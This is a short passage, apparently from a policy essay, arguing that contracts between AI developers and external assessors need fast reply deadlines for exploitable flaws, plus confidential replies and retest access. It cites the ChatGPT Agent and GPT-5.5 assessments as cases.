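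Ninety days would be too long for many AI findings. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and a developer may replace a model within months. A contract could require a reply within five working days for a flaw that attackers can use now, and within 90 days for a weakness in how the company makes decisions. The reply could stay confidential until the developer fixed the flaw, as long as the assessor received it on time. The assessor would also need access to the changed version to retest it. Without a retest, the assessor could be unable to check the developer's reply, as AISI was with GPT-5.5.
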